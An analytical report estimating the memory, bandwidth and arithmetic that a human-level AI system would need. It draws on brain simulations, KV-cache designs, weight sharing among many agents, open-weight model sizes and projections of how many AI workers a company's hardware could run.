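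Feng and colleagues bundled messages heading in the same direction. Spikes in their model took an average of 76 time steps to travel along axons, so the program could send them while other calculations continued. This worked well for the whole brain but less well when each node had little to calculate. With a model of half a brain, doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 reduced scaling efficiency from 93% to 71%, because the calculations no longer took long enough to cover the communication time.

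GPUs have a further delay that more chips can't remove. *Constructive community race* (2025) explains that a simulation usually has to start several small programs on the GPU at every time step, and that each start took at least 2.5 microseconds on one NVIDIA system. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 40 starts per step would use up all the available time and leave none for calculation. The starts would take a smaller share of longer steps, which is one reason not to copy the timing of neurons more closely than necessary.

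### Why a simulation is a poor guide to a human-level system

The hardware a simulation needs depends heavily on how much biological detail it includes. In 2025, researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The Allen Institute, which helped lead the project, says the model tracks ions and voltages along the branches of each neuron. The simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, with about 62 neurons on each. LineShine simulated 4.7 million simpler neurons per node. The machines differ, but most of this 75,000-fold gap comes from how detailed the neurons are.

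A neuroscientist studying how the brain works may want that detail even if it has no effect on behaviour. In a May 2026 article by the Allen Institute, Max Schons, who led a report on brain emulation, defines emulation as replicating the architecture that produces the behaviour. He says language models can reproduce some human behaviour without sharing that architecture. According to the article, a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre and is a few decades away. Neither estimate applies to a machine that only has to do a person's work.

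In other respects, simulations need less than a human-level system would. CerebroSim reproduces the brain's resting activity, in health and in epilepsy, but it doesn't read, plan or remember anything. Its builders took the number of neurons in each small region, and the strength of the links between regions, from brain scans, but drew the individual connections and weights at random. A program can regenerate those weights from a short formula because they contain no knowledge. The weights of a human-level system would have to hold what it had learned, so a short formula couldn't regenerate them.

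The system might need fewer than 1,250 H100s if much of the brain's wiring is random or innate, because a program could regenerate that wiring and store only what learning had changed. How many fewer depends on how many synapses a lifetime of learning alters, which neuroscientists can't yet measure in people.

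## Can many agents share the same memory?

Holding a brain-scale model in memory takes about 1,250 H100s, and a single agent (one running instance of the system, with its own task) would use about 0.04% of their peak arithmetic speed. Other agents could use the rest if they can all share the same weights. Companies that sell access to language models depend on such sharing, and recent tests show how much of it is possible.

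### Reading the weights once for everyone

A chip that has fetched a weight for one agent can use it for every other agent in the batch before fetching the next weight. The fetch takes the same time however many agents share it. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte weights, which exactly fill the memory of 20 H100s. To write one token for one user, the chips need time for two things:

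- Arithmetic: 3.2 trillion operations at a combined 6 × 10^16 per second, or about 0.05 milliseconds
- Reading the weights: 1.6 terabytes at a combined 60 terabytes per second, or about 27 milliseconds

The chips therefore use only about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. With 100 users, reading the weights still takes 27 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 5, so the chips use about 20% of that capacity. Each user still gets up to 37 tokens per second, so total output is 100 times as high.

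At about 500 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and any further users slow everyone down. Erdil assumes a higher speed for the H100 than its dense 8-bit speed. Using the dense speed would lower this number to about 300. He acknowledges that real systems have other overheads, such as communication between chips, so 20% is optimistic for 100 users. His 20 chips also have no memory left for the users' conversations, so an operator would need more chips.

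Batching favours large operators. Erdil calculates that if each customer uses the service for ten minutes a day, it takes about 144,000 customers to keep 1,000 active at any moment, and perhaps close to a million to run the service well around the clock. Someone who runs the same model alone might pay 1,000 times as much per token. The brain avoids this problem, even though it serves only one person, because each synapse applies its own weight where it is stored.

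Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also has 1.6 trillion weights, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it uses only 49 billion of them for each token. Most of its weights belong to groups called experts. Each layer has 384 of these, and a token uses 6 of them, plus one more that all tokens share. A batch of 64 tokens therefore gives each of the 384 one token on average, so the batch has to be 64 times as large as in a conventional model for the chips to reuse the experts' weights as often.

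### Why the first agent costs the most

Jacob Cannell uses the same reasoning to claim that the roughly 1,000 GPUs needed to hold one brain-scale model could run about 1,000 agents, since each agent needs only about one GPU's worth of arithmetic. Running even one agent requires all the memory, so adding the other 999 takes little extra hardware.

Cannell thinks more GPUs would add agents without making any of them think faster. A million GPUs would hold 1,000 different brain-scale models and run 1,000 instances of each. He estimates that each agent would use about one kilowatt of power.

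The number of agents depends on how much arithmetic each one needs. At 30% utilisation, the 1,250 H100s that hold a brain-scale model provide 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is enough for:

- 7,500 agents at 10^14 FLOP/s each
- 750 agents at 10^15 FLOP/s each
- 7 agents at 10^17 FLOP/s each

Cannell's figure of 1,000 agents is close to the middle case, but it doesn't fit his argument about dense grids. That argument implies that each agent needs 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s and that reading the grid takes the bandwidth of 30,000 H100s. Those chips could serve only about 90 agents, or one per 330 chips.

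A program that fetches weights only when spikes arrive needs less arithmetic, but its agents can share fetches less easily. Two agents can use the same fetch only if the same synapse receives a spike in both at about the same time. Suppose the program works in steps of ten milliseconds. At one spike per second, each synapse is active in 1% of the steps, so with 1,000 agents each fetch serves about ten. At 0.1 spikes per second, each fetch serves only one or two. In both cases the chips have to fetch most of the model at every step, 100 times per second, but H100s can read their whole memory only 42 times per second. The agents would have to run more slowly than a brain, or the program would have to use longer steps.

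#### The memory formulas

Let W be the memory that the weights take up, K the working memory of one agent, and n the number of agents. The total is:

- With shared weights: W + n × K
- With separate weights for each agent: n × (W + K)

Ignoring K, 1,000 agents sharing one 100-terabyte model need 100 terabytes, or the memory of 1,250 H100s, while separate copies need 100,000 terabytes, or the memory of 1.25 million H100s. Sharing matters much less for a compact 100-gigabyte system, because 1,000 separate copies need only as much memory as one brain-scale model.

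K may be too large to ignore. An agent that runs a copy of the brain's circuit has to track the state of its own neurons. At one byte for each of 86 billion neurons, K is 86 gigabytes. For 1,000 agents that adds 86 terabytes, which raises the total to 186 terabytes, or the memory of about 2,300 H100s. If each agent also needed a byte of temporary state for every synapse, K would be as large as W, and sharing the weights would save only about half the memory.

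### How large is an agent's working memory?

For a language model, K is mostly the KV cache. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To write the next token, it compares a third list, the query, with the keys of the earlier tokens and adds up their values, weighted by how well each key matches. These keys and values don't change, so the program stores them in the cache instead of computing them again.

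In an ordinary model, the size of the cache is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value, and the heads are sets of keys and values that the model computes in parallel. A common design has eight heads with 128 numbers each, and each number takes 2 bytes. A model with this design and 61 layers, the same number as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would store 2 × 61 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 250 kilobytes per token. One agent with a million tokens of history would need about 250 gigabytes, most of the memory of a Rubin.

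*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens its models need only about 2% of the memory this common design needs, or about 5 kilobytes per token. They save memory mainly by combining the entries of neighbouring tokens into one. Half of the layers combine four tokens at a time, and most of the others combine 128.

DeepSeek's next model reduced the cache further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the size:

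- One entry, which serves as both key and value, has 512 numbers at 4 bits each. With its scale factors, it takes 288 bytes.
- An index key, which the model uses to find relevant entries, has 128 numbers at 4 bits each and takes 68 bytes with its scale factors.
- Only 4 of the 40 layers add entries for the whole history, and nearly all the others reuse them. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token. That makes 2.5 entries per token.
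- The total is 2.5 × (288 + 68), or 890 bytes per token.

Each layer also keeps separate entries for the latest 128 tokens, but these take up a fixed amount of memory.

| Design | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens | Million-token agents per free terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common design, 61 layers | 250 KB | 250 GB | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50 KB | 50 GB | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 KB | 5 GB | 200 |
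| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB | 1,100 |

DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash also performs better than the earlier V4-Flash, although its cache is only a quarter as large. But it has nearly twice as many weights, 552 billion instead of 284 billion. At half a byte per weight, the extra weights take up 134 gigabytes, while the smaller cache saves about 2.7 gigabytes for each agent with a million tokens of context. The new model therefore uses less memory overall only when more than about 50 such agents share its weights.

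Batching doesn't reduce the bandwidth needed for the cache, because each agent has its own. In the common design, an agent with 100,000 tokens of history has a 25-gigabyte cache, and the model reads all of it for each new token. At 50 tokens per second, a single agent needs 1.25 terabytes per second, more than a third of an H100's bandwidth. DeepSeek's recent models use sparse attention, selecting a limited number of cache entries and reading only those in full. Partly for this reason, V4.1-Flash needs only a quarter more arithmetic per token with a million tokens of history than with 4,000.

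### When do long-running agents fill the memory?

If C is the total memory of the chips, the number of agents that fit is (C − W) ÷ K. K grows as an agent works, and Denneman gives three reasons in *Durable Agentic AI Sessions in GPU Memory*. The full result of each tool call goes into the agent's history, and the same query may return 500 tokens one day and 8,000 the next. Many models also write long chains of reasoning that the user never sees. Finally, the agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step.

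His example is an agent that reviews how a company uses its GPUs and then requests more of them. It runs on GPT-oss 120B, whose weights take up about 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. Each agent's cache grows by 0.035 megabytes per token and reaches 854 megabytes after ten steps, so the remaining 20 gigabytes could hold the caches of about 23 such agents. If each agent had 100,000 tokens of history, only five would fit.

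#### Measurements with coding agents

In August 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released AgentX, a test that replays recorded work by coding agents on different chips. The firm started with 393 of its own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced the content while keeping the pattern of requests (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. One request in a hundred had more than 675,000 input tokens.

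SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares servers with B200 chips (Blackwell) to servers with B300 chips (Blackwell Ultra), which have 50% more memory. The hit rate is the share of input tokens whose keys and values the server finds in its cache instead of computing them again.

| | Eight B200s | Eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 196 | 384 |
| Total HBM | 1.5 TB | 2.3 TB |
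| Tokens cached in HBM | 22 million | 43 million |
| Hit rate in HBM | 73% | 91% |
| Additional hit rate in ordinary DRAM | nearly 20% | 1.4% |

The B300s have 50% more memory but cached twice as many tokens, because the weights take up the same space on both servers. The 1.6 trillion weights need about 800 gigabytes at roughly half a byte each, which leaves about 700 gigabytes on the B200s and 1,500 on the B300s.

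These figures also suggest that the cache takes much more memory in practice than the V4 design needs for its compressed entries. Dividing the free memory by the number of tokens gives about 34 kilobytes per token, roughly seven times as much. Part of the difference is probably the separate entries for recent tokens, which the server keeps at several points in each conversation so that it can resume from those points. The server also needs some memory for its calculations.

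The lower hit rate on the B200s is harder to explain, because both servers had the same room per agent, about 112,000 tokens. One possible reason is that each chip in this setup has its own cache. A 675,000-token session fills about a quarter of a B200's cache but only an eighth of a B300's, so a few long sessions on a B200 can push out more of the other sessions.

Splitting the cache between chips can cause much bigger losses. In a test with another model, MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found a hit rate of 28.8% when 96% was possible. Each of four chips kept its own quarter of the cache, and when a session returned to the wrong chip, that chip had to recompute the whole history.

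The older H200 is less suited to serving many agents because the weights leave little room in its memory. Eight H200s hold 1.1 terabytes in total, of which only about 300 gigabytes remain for the cache. SemiAnalysis found that they gave competitive value with few agents but could not keep up with the newer chips when there were many.

#### One user compared with many

It's hard to measure exactly how much output a chip gains from sharing. LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026) reports more than 500 tokens per second for a single user of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights, on eight B300s, or about 63 tokens per second per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.3 on B300* reports 34,534 tokens per second per chip for the model's successor, GLM-5.3, when each user receives 50 tokens per second.

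The second figure is about 550 times the first, but it appears to count input tokens as well as output. If the requests had the same ratio of input to output as the median request to DeepSeek V4 Pro, only about 160 of the 34,534 tokens would be output. Each chip would then generate two to three times as much output when serving many users as when serving one, while also processing their long inputs, and each user would get a tenth of the speed.

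Operators also have to choose between higher total output and shorter waits. Quilici and colleagues report that in a test with V4 Pro, giving the chips more time to write before they started on new inputs raised output by 141%, while the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

### Moving the cache out of fast memory

When a server runs out of GPU memory for the cache, it can delete an agent's entries and recompute them later, or move them to the ordinary DRAM beside the processors. *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, explains the drawbacks of both. Recomputing makes the agent wait while the model processes the agent's whole history again. Moving the entries to DRAM frees GPU memory while an agent is idle, but a conventional model needs them all back on the GPU to generate the next token.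 GPU memory therefore limits how many agents can generate text at the same time.

For coding agents, moving the cache works much better than recomputing it. Quilici and colleagues report that moving it gave 81.7% more output with DeepSeek V4 and reduced average time per request by 46.6%. They recommend 1.5 to 3 times as much DRAM for the cache as HBM, because the server usually keeps a copy in DRAM of everything in HBM. But DRAM can't make up for too little HBM, since delays became unreasonable when the H200s relied on DRAM to serve many agents.

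Sparse attention should allow more of the cache to stay in DRAM, since the model reads only a small part of it for each token. According to LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026), servers have normally still kept the full cache in HBM so they can reach any part of it quickly. HiSparse keeps the full cache in DRAM and only the selected entries on the GPU. According to the documentation of SGLang, another program for running models, this works without loss of accuracy. Quilici and colleagues say HiSparse helps with long histories but doesn't yet increase output when there are many agents.

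Flash storage can hold caches that nobody needs immediately. DeepSeek keeps the main part of each V4.1-Flash cache on solid-state drives or in DRAM for at least 72 hours. At 890 bytes per token, a 100-terabyte drive could hold over 100,000 histories of a million tokens each, and reading one back at 10 gigabytes per second would take about a tenth of a second. The entries for the latest tokens stay in DRAM for only a few minutes. If they are gone when the user returns, the model reprocesses the last 128 tokens to restore them approximately, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports almost no loss of quality.

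Agents can also share parts of the cache. If many agents start with the same instructions, the server can compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them for all of them. *DeepSeek-V4* describes storing these shared keys and values on disk. Only the unshared part of an agent's history then counts towards its K.

### What if every agent learns for itself?

Agents can share weights because today's language models normally keep them fixed during use. What an agent learns while working goes into its history and KV cache. If a human-level system has to keep learning, as Byrnes thinks, and that learning changes the weights, the agents' weights will gradually diverge. Each fetched weight is then useful to only one agent, and the memory needed rises from W + n × K to n × (W + K).

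There are several ways to avoid storing a full copy for each agent. For 1,000 agents that start from the same 100-terabyte model, and again ignoring K, the totals are:

| Where an agent stores what it learns | Private memory per agent | H100s for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the weights | 100 TB | 1,250,000 |
| List of changed weights, if 1% change | 7 TB | about 89,000 |
| Added weights, 1% of the model's size | 1 TB | 13,750 |
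| Added weights, 0.1% of the model's size | 100 GB | 2,500 |
| Text notes | a few megabytes, outside the GPUs | 1,250 |

The list of changes takes seven bytes per changed weight, because the program stores each weight's position as well as its new value. The 1% figure is only an assumption.

#### Small sets of added weights

An adapter stores changes more compactly. Suppose a layer has a grid of 7,168 by 7,168 weights, or about 51 million. An adapter can change this grid by adding the product of two thin grids, 7,168 by 16 and 16 by 7,168, which together have only about 229,000 weights, or 0.45% as many. The total memory for n agents is then W + n × (A + K), where A is the size of one adapter.

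If an adapter stores about 2 bits per weight, as in the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, its size depends on how much the agent has to learn:

- One year of learning at Landauer's rate of two bits per second is 42 million bits, which would need an adapter with 21 million weights. At one byte each, that is 21 megabytes.
- His estimate for a lifetime, 10^9 bits, would need 500 million weights, or half a gigabyte.
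- Byrnes's upper limit of 100 gigabytes would need 400 billion weights, or 400 gigabytes. With the shared model, 1,000 agents would need 500 terabytes, or 6,250 H100s.

Even the largest of these adapters takes far less memory than a full copy of a brain-scale model. But the 2 bits measure how much an adapter can memorise, and learning a new skill may require changes that two thin grids can't represent. Adapters also use bandwidth that the agents can't share. A model that read a 400-gigabyte adapter ten times per second would need 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth for each agent, more than an H100 provides.

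Some of an agent's weights could stay in slower memory. V4.1-Flash has 196 billion weights in lookup tables, in addition to the 552 billion counted above. The last few tokens determine which rows the model needs, so the server can fetch those rows from ordinary DRAM before the model reaches the layer that uses them. DeepSeek sets these tables during training, and all users share them. If each of 1,000 agents had its own tables, they would take up 196 terabytes at one byte per weight, about as much as the DRAM in four of NVIDIA's Rubin racks.

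#### Notes outside the model

Text is by far the most compact way to store what an agent learns. A million tokens of English take about 4 megabytes as text, but 5 gigabytes in V4-Pro's KV cache. Denneman explains that agents already keep their history as text outside the GPU. Any server with the same model can therefore take over an agent's work, although in many systems the history is lost if the program running the agent restarts before saving it.

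An agent that stores its notes as text has to process them when it uses them. V4-Pro needs about 10^11 FLOPs per token, not counting the comparison with earlier tokens, so reading a million tokens takes about 10^17 FLOPs. An H100 at 30% utilisation would take nearly three minutes to do this. Storing the cache avoids the calculation but takes more than 1,000 times as much space as storing the text.

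V4-Pro can work with at most a million tokens at a time, and some of the recorded coding sessions already come close to that. An agent that works for months would have to summarise or search its notes, and it may not know which notes will help until it has read them. *DeepSeek-V4* presents long contexts as a foundation for future work on models that learn while people use them, which suggests that its developers don't think a long history can fully replace such learning.

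#### Learning together

The operator could also periodically train the shared weights on the experiences of all the agents. Memory use would return to W + n × K between training runs, and each agent would benefit from what the others had learned. But the agents would no longer learn separately, so this wouldn't suit customers who want an agent to learn their business without sharing that knowledge with other customers' agents.

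## What do AI systems already in use show about these estimates?

Language models can now do enough cognitive work that their size is evidence of how much hardware such work needs. If a model can do a task, the hardware it runs on must be enough for that task, though less might also be enough. This doesn't show how much hardware is needed for tasks the model can't do.

### How large are the leading models?

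OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. The comparison therefore has to rely on open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. These are some of the leading ones at the end of 2026:

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Memory for the weights | Weights as a share of 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.4 TB | 2.8% |
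| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 0.8 TB | 1.6% |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 0.63 TB | 1.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | – | 0.5 TB | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 0.28 TB | 0.6% |

The Kimi figures come from *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its model, and from Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which reports the same sizes for its successor. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists 1.6 trillion weights for the preview of V4 Pro, while NVIDIA (2026) counts 1.65 trillion in the final version. The total for Mistral Large 4 comes from Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). DeepSeek (2026) gives the V4.1-Flash figures, which leave out the model's lookup tables, and adds that the model uses only 8 billion weights per token when reading.

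Ergo's weight count comes from ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), and its file size, 626 gigabytes, comes from eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. The other memory figures assume half a byte per weight, which is probably a little low, since Ergo's file uses 0.57 bytes per weight.

Kimi K3, the largest of these models, has only one weight for every 36 synapses in the brain. Its weights fit in the memory of 18 H100s or 5 Rubins, while a model with one weight per synapse would fill 625 H100s at the same precision.

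Closed models could be larger than the open ones in the table. Epoch AI has estimated from the outside that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token, compared with 16 to 104 billion for the open models. The estimate doesn't cover GPT-5's total size.

### How much arithmetic does human speed take?

The arithmetic a model needs depends on how fast it has to write. Epoch AI puts the speed of human thought at 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. That is 8.3 tokens per second. A model performs about two FLOPs per token for each weight it uses, so:

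FLOP/s = 2 × weights used per token × tokens per second

Kimi K3 needs 2 × 104 billion × 8.3, or about 1.7 × 10^12, FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, is nearly 600 times as high, and even the bottom of his range is six times as high. V4 Pro needs about half as much arithmetic as Kimi K3, and V4.1-Flash needs about a sixth as much.

These figures leave out the computation needed for reading and for comparing each new token with earlier ones. They also depend on the assumed speed. Other forecasters have used speeds from about 1 token per second, the speed of typing, to 13. At 13 tokens per second, Kimi K3 would still need less than 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

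A bigger problem is that one token from a model may accomplish less than one token of human thought. Epoch AI also looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. To keep pace with the person, it would have to produce 28 to 280 tokens per second. At Epoch's estimate of 100 to 600 billion FLOPs per token, that would require 3 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The top of this range is above Byrnes's limit of 10^14 but only a fifth of 10^15.

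Current models can also work much faster than people while using less computing power than the brain's estimated total. Ergo writes about 400 tokens per second in Amazon's standard service, nearly 50 times Epoch's figure for the speed of human thought, and uses about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s to do so. In a faster mode that uses an additional SRAM-based chip, it writes 2,200 tokens per second and uses about 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

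#### The balance between memory and arithmetic

A language model running at human speed is limited by memory capacity rather than arithmetic, as a brain-scale model would be. Kimi K3 at 8.3 tokens per second uses about 0.3% of the arithmetic one H100 can do at 30% utilisation. Fetching the weights for each token takes about 430 gigabytes per second, an eighth of the chip's bandwidth. But the model needs 18 H100s to hold its weights. It needs about 0.8 bytes of memory for each FLOP/s it uses, compared with 0.1 for a brain with 100 terabytes of memory and a speed of 10^15 FLOP/s.

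These models have also become more like the brain in that they use only a small part of a large memory at a time. GPT-3 used all of its weights for every token, but Kimi K3 uses less than 4%. A token takes about 0.12 seconds at human speed, and at Carlsmith's firing rates an average synapse has a 1% to 12% chance of receiving a spike in that time. The similarity may be a coincidence.

### What can models of this size do?

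On tests of academic knowledge, the best open models do about as well as the closed ones. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 correctly answered 93.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Using software tools, K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, scored 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57.2%.

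The same models do worse on long pieces of work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of work by AI agents, K3.1 Pro scored 43.2%, Opus 5.5 scored 42.6% and Astra scored 41.8%. On a test of understanding PDF documents, all three got about a third of the tasks right. Metro Libre takes the K3.1 Pro comparisons from Moonshot's announcement, and companies tend to publicise tests on which their models do well. The scores also don't show how an average person would do on the same tests.

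METR compares models with people by estimating a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and open models reach the same horizon as closed ones about four months later. If that lag holds, it matters less that the sizes of closed models are unpublished, because open models of known size can soon do the same work.

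Reliability is a more obvious weakness. *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a revised V4.1-Flash answered 43% of questions correctly on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. That was among the best results for an open model, but the model ranked near the bottom for hallucination because it often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A larger memory would let it store more facts but would not necessarily make it better at detecting whether it has stored a given fact.

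#### Does a larger model do better?

The performance of AI models does not closely follow their size. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash scores higher than V4 Pro, which has three times as many weights, and the company has begun to phase out the larger model. Amazon ranks Ergo first among open models on its own unpublished tests, ahead of models with more weights.

Moonshot improved its model without changing its number of weights. Kimi K3 scored 28.3% on Agents' Last Exam in July, and K3.1 Pro scored 43.2% in October. The test may have been run differently each time, since the first score comes from its public leaderboard and the second from Moonshot. Training data also affect performance. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training, and the finished model solved 81% of the problems on a security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

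These comparisons suggest that developers had not been getting as much as they could out of a given amount of memory. Size may still matter, because a larger model trained with the newest methods might do even better.

### Hinton's argument from knowledge

The AI models of 2023 had about a trillion connections, a hundredth as many as the brain, yet they held far more facts than any one person. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, therefore suggested that backpropagation, the method that works out how to change each weight during training, might store more knowledge per connection than the brain's own way of learning does.

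The measured capacity of language models supports the part of his argument about facts. If the 2 to 3.6 bits per weight that researchers found in smaller models also apply to Kimi K3, it can hold 6 to 10 trillion bits. Even if a person learns 100 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, the model would hold at least 50 times as much.

Critics reply that these models need far more data than people do. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens. Someone who took in words for 16 hours a day, at Epoch's figure for the speed of human thought, would reach about 4.4 billion tokens by age 25. V4 Pro's training data was about 7,000 times larger. People also learn from what they see, hear and touch, so the real gap is smaller, but that experience doesn't obviously replace trillions of words about law or chemistry.

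Hinton has pointed out that the brain has a huge number of connections and very little experience to train them with. V4 Pro was trained on 20 tokens per weight, while the 25-year-old has about 23,000 synapses per token. If extra connections help the brain learn from few examples, it may be using more memory so that it needs less data, while a language model does the opposite. A small model could then store everything a person knows but be unable to learn it as quickly.

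This is close to Byrnes's suggestion that the brain uses spare capacity to keep track of many unproven ideas. There is no direct evidence that people need so little data because they have so many synapses. Evolution may have given the brain a better starting point, or the brain may use a better learning method. Neither would require much more memory.

A second reply to Hinton's argument is that people learn on the job, whereas current models normally keep their weights fixed during use. Epoch AI raises a third, that people can do many tasks that current models can't do with any amount of computing power. Both replies weaken the argument less if better training can add the missing abilities without a larger network. That might be possible, since training seems to have added abilities this way between K3 and K3.1 Pro. If the missing abilities depend on a much larger network, the memory needs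 of today's models are a poor guide to those of a human-level system.

### Seven million digital workers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware around September 2025 to run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Each digital worker does as much as a person does in an eight-hour day, but only on tasks that the model can already do.

Epoch estimated the number of tokens GPT-5 could produce each day in two ways:

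- From hardware: OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models. At a utilisation of 5% to 30%, these could perform about 10^25 FLOPs per day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOPs per token, that makes roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens.
- From usage: ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages per day. At 4,000 tokens each, and with another quarter for businesses that connect their own software to the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens.

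Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens per day. Epoch then converted tokens into workers in two ways. At 240,000 tokens per day, the speed of human thought, the total equals about 80 million workers. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 would need 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a person's working day, which reduces the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch combined the two approaches to get the median of 7 million.

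#### Checking the comparison with the brain

Epoch also divides the same computing power by an estimate for the brain. Spread over a day, 10^25 FLOPs is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If each worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s, that is enough for roughly 100,000 workers.

Epoch calls this about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 60 to 70 times as many. The earlier figure of 80 million does not give 500 either, since it is 700 to 800 times as many as 100,000.

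Another difference is that the 100,000 simulated brains run 24 hours a day, while a digital worker does eight hours of work. Measured in digital workers, the brain-based estimate is about 350,000. That is a twentieth of Epoch's median and just below the bottom of its 90% interval, so the two methods disagree much less than Epoch suggests.

Dividing 10^25 FLOPs per day among 7 million workers gives each about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOPs. Over eight hours that is 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, within Carlsmith's range and half of Byrnes's limit. This supports the lower half of Carlsmith's range but doesn't rule out the upper half, because the workers can do only part of what people do.

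### Counting future AI workers

Several other people have estimated how many AI workers a company could run, mostly by dividing computing power by the amount one worker needs. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it, each writing about ten words per second. He expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected perhaps 100 million human equivalents soon after human-level AI arrives. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. None of these estimates includes a check that the chips have enough memory, although Aschenbrenner's is based on token prices, which partly reflect the cost of memory.

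Projections for a single company in 2030 range even more widely. Suppose that its largest training run uses about 2 × 10^29 FLOPs over 100 days, and that afterwards the same chips run the finished model. The number of workers then depends on how much computing each one needs:

| Assumption about 2030 | Number of AI workers | Is memory considered? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and running need the same ratio of computing power as for GPT-3 | 8,000 to 90,000 | No |
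| Each worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s | 22 million | No |
| A model 100 times the size of GPT-4 runs on the equivalent of 100 million H100s | 20 to 225 million | Bandwidth only |
| A token takes no more computing than it did with GPT-4 | 6 billion | No |

The lowest projection assumes that training a model in 2030 will take about 900 billion times as much arithmetic as producing one token, as it did for GPT-3. That implies a model with about 10^17 weights, or 1,000 times as many as the brain has synapses. Developers have instead trained smaller models on more data, so this projection is probably far too low.

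The third projection starts from Benjamin Todd's estimate that GPT-4 can produce about 256 tokens per second on an H100, after accounting for the chip's limited bandwidth. A model 100 times as large would produce about 2.6 tokens per second. If chips come closer to using their full bandwidth, the number of workers rises to between 65 and 750 million.

The third projection doesn't account for memory capacity. According to unconfirmed reports, GPT-4 has 1.76 trillion weights. A model 100 times as large would have 1.8 × 10^14, about as many as the brain has synapses. At one byte per weight, it would fill the memory of 2,200 H100s, so 100 million H100s could hold about 45,000 copies. Each copy would have to serve about 440 of the 20 million workers, so the H100s would have enough memory for the weights only if workers can share a copy.

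All four projections assume that an AI worker is as productive as a person for the same number of tokens or FLOPs. If the AI needs 100 times as many, the number of workers falls by a factor of 100. Byrnes would get a larger number of workers, because he would divide by 10^14 FLOP/s instead of 10^15 and count all the world's computers rather than one company's. He would count them all because a company with human-level AI could outbid most other customers for computing power.

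### How far does this evidence favour a small memory?

Current models are good evidence that a machine can do a great deal of skilled work without storing a number for every synapse in the brain. Their weights take up 0.3 to 1.4 terabytes, roughly 70 to 360 times less than the 100 terabytes a brain-scale model would need at one byte per weight. DeepSeek replaced V4 Pro with a model a third of its size, which suggests that memory needs for this kind of work may fall further.

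The evidence for Byrnes's much lower figure is weaker. Even V4.1-Flash takes up nearly three times his upper limit of 100 gigabytes, and Kimi K3 takes up 14 times as much. He could answer that these models store far more facts than a person needs, so a model with only one person's knowledge could be smaller, but nobody has built such a model and shown that it can do everything a person does. Byrnes also doesn't expect human-level AI to be a language model, so the performance of language models at their present size wouldn't directly test his design.

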